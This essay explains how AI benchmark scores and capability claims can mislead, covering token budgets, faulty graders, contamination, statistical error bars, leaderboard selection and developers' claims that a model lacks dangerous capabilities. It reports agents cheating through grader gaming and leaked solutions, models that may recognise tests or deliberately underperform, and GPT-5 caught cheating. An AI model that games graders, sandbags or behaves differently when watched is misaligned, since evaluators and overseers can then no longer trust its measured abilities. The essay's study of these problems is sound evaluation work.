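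| Benchmark | Subject | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

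The gains in software are small because the typical token limits were already high. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. By contrast, HealthBench's typical limit is very low, but models still gained almost nothing from a larger one. AISI suggests that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

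AISI recommends publishing a curve of score against budget instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising at its last point, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A budget can even be too small for the model to succeed at all, as it was in Apple's largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

A generous test setting can lead readers to overestimate a model. For each of Astra's launch scores, OpenAI reported the highest result at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper level may get worse results.

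### Attempts, safeguards and versions

On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The four-attempt figure overestimates how often a model will succeed for someone who acts on its first answer.

Feedback between attempts also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, so a user who sees only the final answer may gain less than even the 9.3 points.

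Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests. The score is therefore relevant to how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed, but not to what an ordinary customer can get from it.

A score also depends on how the evaluator handles refusals. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused questions on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI substituted answers from Claude Opus 5 and disclosed this in a footnote. The published score of 58.1% therefore combines answers from two models. Counting the refusals as failures would probably have lowered it.

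One model name can refer to several slightly different systems. The GPT-5.6 Sol that software developers use differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat window. Companies that host the same model may also set different limits on how much text it can handle, or store its parameters at lower precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published scores to catch a degraded copy before the main test.

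### Graders and answer keys

One problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is to find the tension in a rope around three balls, with a fourth on top, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But the grader compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review such failures on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks that draw on published material, 148 of the 152 failures reviewed came from a faulty grader or question. GPT-5.6 Sol's PHYBench score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers replaced the grader and dropped flawed questions.

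That rise may be too large, because on four of the benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They could therefore find unfair failures but not undeserved successes. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, allows a cleaner comparison because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs, and used the same grader before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

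The experts who write an answer key can also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues' final TheoPhysEval results include one error by Astra, but they had at first recorded several more. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the solutions were corrected, Astra's answers in all the additional cases turned out to be right. Without this check, an otherwise careful paper would have underclaimed Astra's performance.

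Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model's answers never match the wrong ones. A model that correctly solves 60% of the problems will have about 43% marked wrong, and mistakes in the key will account for only 3 of those 43 percentage points. A model that correctly solves 98% will have about 7% marked wrong, and mistakes in the key will account for about 5 of those 7 points.

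### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination usually makes a score too high. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so models may have read about them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original test to 39.0% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new test may also be harder, so these drops do not measure contamination alone, but they do show that Astra's original score greatly overstated how often it would succeed on new flaws.

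Agents did nearly as well on TheoPhysEval without web search as with it, which suggests that they had memorised many published formulas, as an expert might. Knowing a subject's literature is not contamination, and the answers to the problems were unpublished. However, Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out a leak, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve the problems.

An agent can also find a shortcut during the test. Evaluators discover this by reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did in each run. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search the transcripts of past evaluations and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

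Hamin and Edelman found that cheating produced between 0.1% and 4.8% of results on the affected benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases. Even a few percentage points can matter, because the leading models' scores often differ by no more than that. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes and set clear rules in the prompt. A report can then state how many successes the evaluator threw out.

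### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for some time the best-known test of AI coding, had both kinds of defect. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Some of these tests require details that are not in the report.

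In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems and discarded 68.3% of them because at least one reviewer had found a serious fault. It chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's best score on the new set was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original. It also warns that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the problems.

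By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution, for instance by requiring a function name that the task did not mention.

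The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so the best published score was already close to the most a model could reach without special knowledge.

Some models had that knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's later history. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

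The same faulty test can therefore deflate one model's score and inflate another's. A model that programs well but has never seen the project can write a correct fix and fail, while a weaker model that has memorized the original fix passes. The 31 problems accounted for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests so loose that incomplete fixes pass. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task verdicts after either audit. Other people therefore cannot use them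 to recalculate old scores without the broken tasks.

### Elicitation on separate items

Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

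But a search for the highest-scoring settings can also find ones that suit only the test items. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts it receives. The highest-scoring prompt will reach about 87% on average through luck alone, so an evaluator who reports that score overclaims.

To prevent this, the International Network's guidance of July 2026 recommends dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

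- **Exploration:** two to five items, which the evaluator studies closely to see how the model behaves.
- **Tuning:** typically 70% to 80% of the items, for trying out prompts and other settings.
- **Final evaluation:** typically 20% to 30%, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning.

The reported score comes only from the final set, so a prompt that did well in tuning by luck doesn't inflate it. But the score is less precise because it is based on fewer questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which would leave only 40 to 60 for the final score. The International Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators can use a smaller share of a very large benchmark for tuning. The Network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the test was fair to the model.

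### Equal settings or each model at its best

ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores because they measure different things. The standard scaffold score shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. The other score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. A researcher studying whether models can manage their own notes needs the first score, while the second is more useful to a company choosing a model or an official judging its risks.

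Testing every model with the same settings favors some models over others. For example, discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model that was trained to rely on it. But letting each developer choose its own settings favors whoever spends the most on tuning, and the settings OpenAI recommends are features of a service it sells. The International Network allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but it wants the same grader and scoring rules in every comparison.

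Mixing the two approaches in one table causes confusion. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Astra's score comes from OpenAI's preferred settings, while Sol's matches the score it had received with the standard scaffold. If both used the standard scaffold, Astra would still lead widely, by 62.7% to 7.8%. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the effect of the scaffold (or "harness"). With much the same settings as Astra, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, so most of the difference between their scores must come from the models.

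### Two launch scores that cannot be compared

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. In their launch announcements of September 2026, Anthropic reported 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores put Opus 5 ahead by 2.8 points, but OpenAI's own table lists Opus 5 at 70.2%, which puts Astra ahead by 2.4. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Meta published a third figure for Opus 5, 68.3%.

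OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the disagreement. Its scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and they include partial credit. Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Even within OpenAI's table, the benchmark's makers ran Opus 5, while OpenAI ran Astra and took its best result at any reasoning effort.

To make the scores comparable, one evaluator would have to run both models on the same version of the same tasks, with the same grader, partial-credit rule, time and token limits, and number of attempts. The evaluator could give both models the same scaffold and reasoning effort, or let each use its best settings, as long as the report stated which. If nobody can arrange a joint test, the developers could publish their settings and their results for each task, so that outsiders could compare results on the tasks that both had run in the same way. The published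 figures show only that, on the offline tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in OpenAI's test and Opus 5 scored 70.2% in the benchmark makers' test.

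## Statistical uncertainty in scores, comparisons and failures

Chance affects a score even when the evaluator holds every test condition fixed. Different questions of the same kind would have produced a different score, and a second run on the same questions might have too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted the standard statistical tools for this problem to language models. Miller noted that developers often print the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

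### One score

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how much a score typically differs from the share the model would get right on an endless supply of similar questions. For 83 correct answers out of 100, it is √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76% to 90% in this case. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true figure. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

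ISED's interval for the same score, 74% to 89%, is slightly lower. Its endpoints match the Wilson interval, which comes from a more careful formula, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The choice of formula matters most for small tests and extreme scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics calculations in TheoPhysEval. The simple formula puts its true success rate between 94% and an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. For a model that solved all 50, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics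 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for questions with a right or wrong answer.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model scores 87 out of 100. Its Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's interval of 74% to 89%. ISED warns that when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to believe that the rival is better. That is correct for these two scores, but overlap is a poor test in general.

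If the two models took separate tests, the standard error of the difference is

SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(3.8² + 3.4²) ≈ 5.0 points

The lead is therefore 4 points, give or take 10. With standard errors of this size, a lead is statistically significant at about 10 points, but the two intervals overlap until the lead reaches about 14, so readers who treat overlapping intervals as a tie will miss real differences.

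Usually both models answer the same questions, which allows a much sharper comparison. Suppose models A and B take the same 1,000-item test:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 800 | 30 |
| **A fails** | 70 | 100 |

A scores 83% and B scores 87%. On 900 items the models did equally well, so the whole lead comes from the 70 items that only B solved and the 30 that only A solved. Score each item +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is B's lead, and its standard error is

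SE = √(((70 + 30)/1,000 − 0.04²)/1,000) ≈ 0.0099

B therefore leads by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval of about 2 to 6 points. The models' separate intervals, 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, still overlap. An exact version of the test, McNemar's test, treats the 100 disagreements as coin flips. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

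Even a paired comparison can't reliably separate scores of 87 and 83 on only 100 items. Even if the higher-scoring model solved everything the other solved plus four more items, chance alone would make all four differences favor the same model one time in eight.

Miller gives a formula for planning a test that is large enough. Let V be the variance of the difference in score from one question to the next, and δ the lead the evaluator wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, the test needs

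n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

In the example above, V is about 0.098, so detecting a 4-point lead takes about 480 questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point lead would take 969 under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000, though many have fewer. Under the same assumptions, a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only leads of 13 points or more if each model answers each question once.

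Counting wins across several benchmarks can also mislead. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares them on three real tests:

| Test | Galleon's lead (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three tests, and by larger margins, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would therefore lean towards Galleon. That goes a little too far, because the significant result is evidence only that Galleon is better at MATH's problems. The other two comparisons are inconclusive, partly because HumanEval has only 164 questions.

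*VeriContest* (2026) detected no difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing computer-checked proofs about programs, and warns that this does not make them equivalent. Microsoft inferred equivalence from the same kind of result when it claimed human parity in translation. To support a claim that two models are equally good, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes a difference of that size.

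Comparing many models at once makes false positives more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, so testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold produces an average of 0.75 false positives if all six models are equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to this case and recommends pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons.

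### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is a fresh piece of evidence. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong for the same reason, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences. Let s with subscripts i and c be the score on question i in group c, and s̄ the average score:

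SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

The added term compares every question with the others in its group. It is zero on average if the results within a group are unrelated, and it grows the more the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong. When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so its 9,622 questions give about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

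Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. An evaluator who collects ten answers to each of 100 questions has 100 groups of ten, and treating the answers as 1,000 separate questions makes the reported interval far too narrow. The correction for grouping needs a reasonably large number of groups, since Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable on small tests.

### These questions or questions like them

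Whether more runs make a score more precise depends on what the score is meant to estimate. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) calculate uncertainty separately for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on similar questions (generalized accuracy).

Suppose two models each score 83 out of 100, one of them steady (always the same 83) and the other erratic (an 83% chance on every question). Their standard errors, in points, are:

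| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions, one run | 0 | 3.8 |
| Questions like them, one run | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Questions like them, average of ten runs | 3.8 | 1.2 |

More runs don't help with the steady model, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Most real models fall somewhere in between. If each question gets K answers, then

SE² = (variance between questions + variance within a question/K)/n

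Miller considers a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but sampling more can remove at most two-thirds of it. Miller advises against making a model less random just to get steadier scores, because that changes its behaviour and may turn variation within questions into variation between them, which repeated sampling can't reduce.

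Sampling several answers to each question often lets evaluators detect much smaller differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when results are paired by question, the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the evaluator uses neither pairing nor repeated answers. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

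A report has to specify which uncertainty its error bars describe. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for variation between runs, and uses paired tests to compare models. An interval based only on repeated runs would be enough for a fixed list of tasks that matter in themselves, such as open mathematical problems, but it would not help a company whose tasks differ from those in the benchmark.

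Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 leading models using the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simple formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, two models can differ significantly on the questions in GPQA Diamond but not on similar questions.

They also propose analysing all the results together with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

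log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

Because all 22 models answered the same questions, their combined results help to estimate how hard each question is. Taking difficulty into account yields nearly the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The difficulty estimates also show that GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for these models, and that a question's difficulty for them had little to do with the difficulty its writer had assigned. An unusually hard question may also have a wrong answer in the key.

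The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Analysts usually assume that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and the simple version above also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all, which would be false for a model with special training in chemistry. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the results. Every estimate of generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are a random sample of a larger population, and evaluators cannot check this against the results. GPQA's questions are not a random sample of all graduate science, so its interval covers only questions that would have passed the same filter.

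### The luck of the winner

Publishing the best of several models inflates a score in the same way as reporting the best of 20 prompts. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model, each on its own 100 questions and each with a true accuracy of 83%. The highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the true accuracy on average, so the developer would publish a score of about 90%. The excess averages 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.5 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. If the developer tests all the variants on the same questions, their sampling errors are partly shared and the excess is smaller.

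On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Developers could test variants in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper argues that this practice inflated the ratings of the few companies that used it heavily. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

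Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

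LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals. It also estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, and said this gain would shrink as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. LMArena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best variant.

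The operators are right about the simulation, and the 17-point gap between identical copies is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. But this supports Singh and colleagues' main point, because a developer who may publish the higher rating benefits from chance. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average, which is much less than 100 but more than the gap between the two copies. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects quality.

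The natural remedy is to collect new votes after a variant is chosen. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), by April 2026 developers could still test several variants, but the leaderboard marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it had collected enough votes after release. If the old votes stay in the average, new votes reduce the excess due to luck but don't eliminate it. With two new votes for every old one, about a third of the excess remains.

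Selecting the highest score inflates it, even when nobody hides any results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where 173 systems had attempted 500 tasks and two shared first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the systems again. Each time, they measured how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen systems were in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test results.

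To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It works on average but may overcorrect in a particular case. It also doesn't account for variation between runs, because each system's published answers stay fixed.

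### Zero successes

Small samples also limit what a failure can show. Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts. The simple formula gives 0% with a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be before 20 straight failures became surprising. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

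p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts this is 13.9%, the limit that *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for a test with no events in 20 cases. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/n:

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
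| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A low success rate can still matter when someone can try many times. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, an evaluator who runs it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes. Someone who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one.

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If 5% is an average over many tasks, the model might solve one task in twenty every time and the rest never. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen task would then succeed only 5% of the time. Without knowing how successes are spread across tasks, we can only say that the figure is between 5% and 92%, so an evaluator who wants to know how often persistent users succeed should repeat individual tasks. Extra attempts also help users more if they can recognise a success, for instance by running a program the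 model wrote.

The same calculation applies to tests that look for harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. A test of 313 prompts would miss this 73% of the time. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful output. Even lower rates can matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that very wide use can make a rare event almost certain to happen eventually.

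### What an interval leaves out

All these calculations account for chance variation in which questions were chosen or how the model answered, but not for flaws in the test itself, such as a faulty answer key. A larger sample does not reduce an error that affects every answer in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 61.0% on CMT-Benchmark, with a Wilson interval of about 47% to 73%. After physicists repaired the questions, it scored 87.2%, far above that interval.

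Contamination can also affect a score more than sampling error does. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues' correction for luck was 0.9 points, while the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved accounted for 6.2 points of its score.

Error bars also leave out the effect of settings that nobody tried. Repeating ARC-AGI-3 a thousand times with the standard scaffold would have measured GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% very precisely, but it would not have revealed that the model could reach 99.9% with a different scaffold. Similarly, the 14% upper limit on the success rate after 20 failures applies only to the prompt, tools and budget the evaluator used.

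Evaluators can correct some biases once they notice them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced in May a new source of votes that would narrow the intervals around its ratings. The new votes favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena had to correct for each bias separately, because more votes would only have made the biased ratings look more certain.

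Published error bars may be too small even for the variation they are meant to cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% below their proper size, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

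## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks a capability, usually a dangerous one, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a developer wrongly announces that its model can't do chemistry, customers go without a useful tool for a while, but the same mistake about helping with a weapon may lead the developer to release the model without protections. Inability claims therefore need stronger evidence than ordinary reports of failure, and they often come from a company with a stake in the result.

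### Duties that begin at a threshold

Leading developers publish safety policies that name capability thresholds and list what the company will do when it reaches one. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's plans at that threshold, which are to record critical development activity, use AI to look for concerning behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research. These measures take money and researchers' time, so a developer gains by judging that it is still below the threshold, even though its marketing gains from making the model look as capable as possible.

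These incentives are a reason to check a developer's claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. In November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its research threshold. That disclosure could also have been self-interested, since investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up.

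A developer can also claim that risk is low because of safeguards, rather than because the model lacks the capability. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Such a gap seriously weakens a claim that relies on the classifiers, but it doesn't affect a claim about what the model can do.

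### What an inability claim assumes

To get from "the model failed our tests" to "the model lacks the capability", a developer needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the danger.
2. The evaluators got as much out of the model as a capable user could.
3. The result falls clearly below a threshold fixed in advance.
4. Later tools or updates will not soon change the result.

If each premise is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

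Testing only for the most extreme form of a danger can miss less extreme forms. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it. METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

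Tests also lose their value as models improve. If a dangerous task requires a simpler skill, a model that lacks the skill can't do the task. Once models pass a test of that skill, the test can no longer rule out the danger, although passing doesn't show that a model can do the dangerous task. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point by August 2026. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" but was less confident in it than before.

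The second premise fails when the evaluators try less hard than an attacker would. Models completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack only with a large token budget, so an evaluator who set a low limit would have wrongly reported that they could not complete it. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, a concern that METR (2026) raised about Anthropic's sabotage tests of Opus 4.6. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely, though the review caught the model cheating in many cases. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also addresses deliberate underperformance in its assessment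 of chemical and biological risks.

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing a model's result can always set it just above that result. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since February. A revision can be an improvement, and the new version does cover acceleration short of full automation. But anyone comparing the February and August reports needs to know that the threshold changed.

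The fourth premise can fail within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the company's acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A card for one of its Haiku models put it at about 1.7 times, and METR's estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was about 1.9. Outsiders who could see only released models would have had a weaker case that progress was speeding up.

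### Anthropic and "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy defines two ways to reach the research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

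Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in the public version of its August report, which covers the period up to 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

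The public statement was consistent with the figure of 1.97, which is less than 2. But most readers would take "less than a factor of 2" to imply some margin, and there was almost none. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The Associated Press quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

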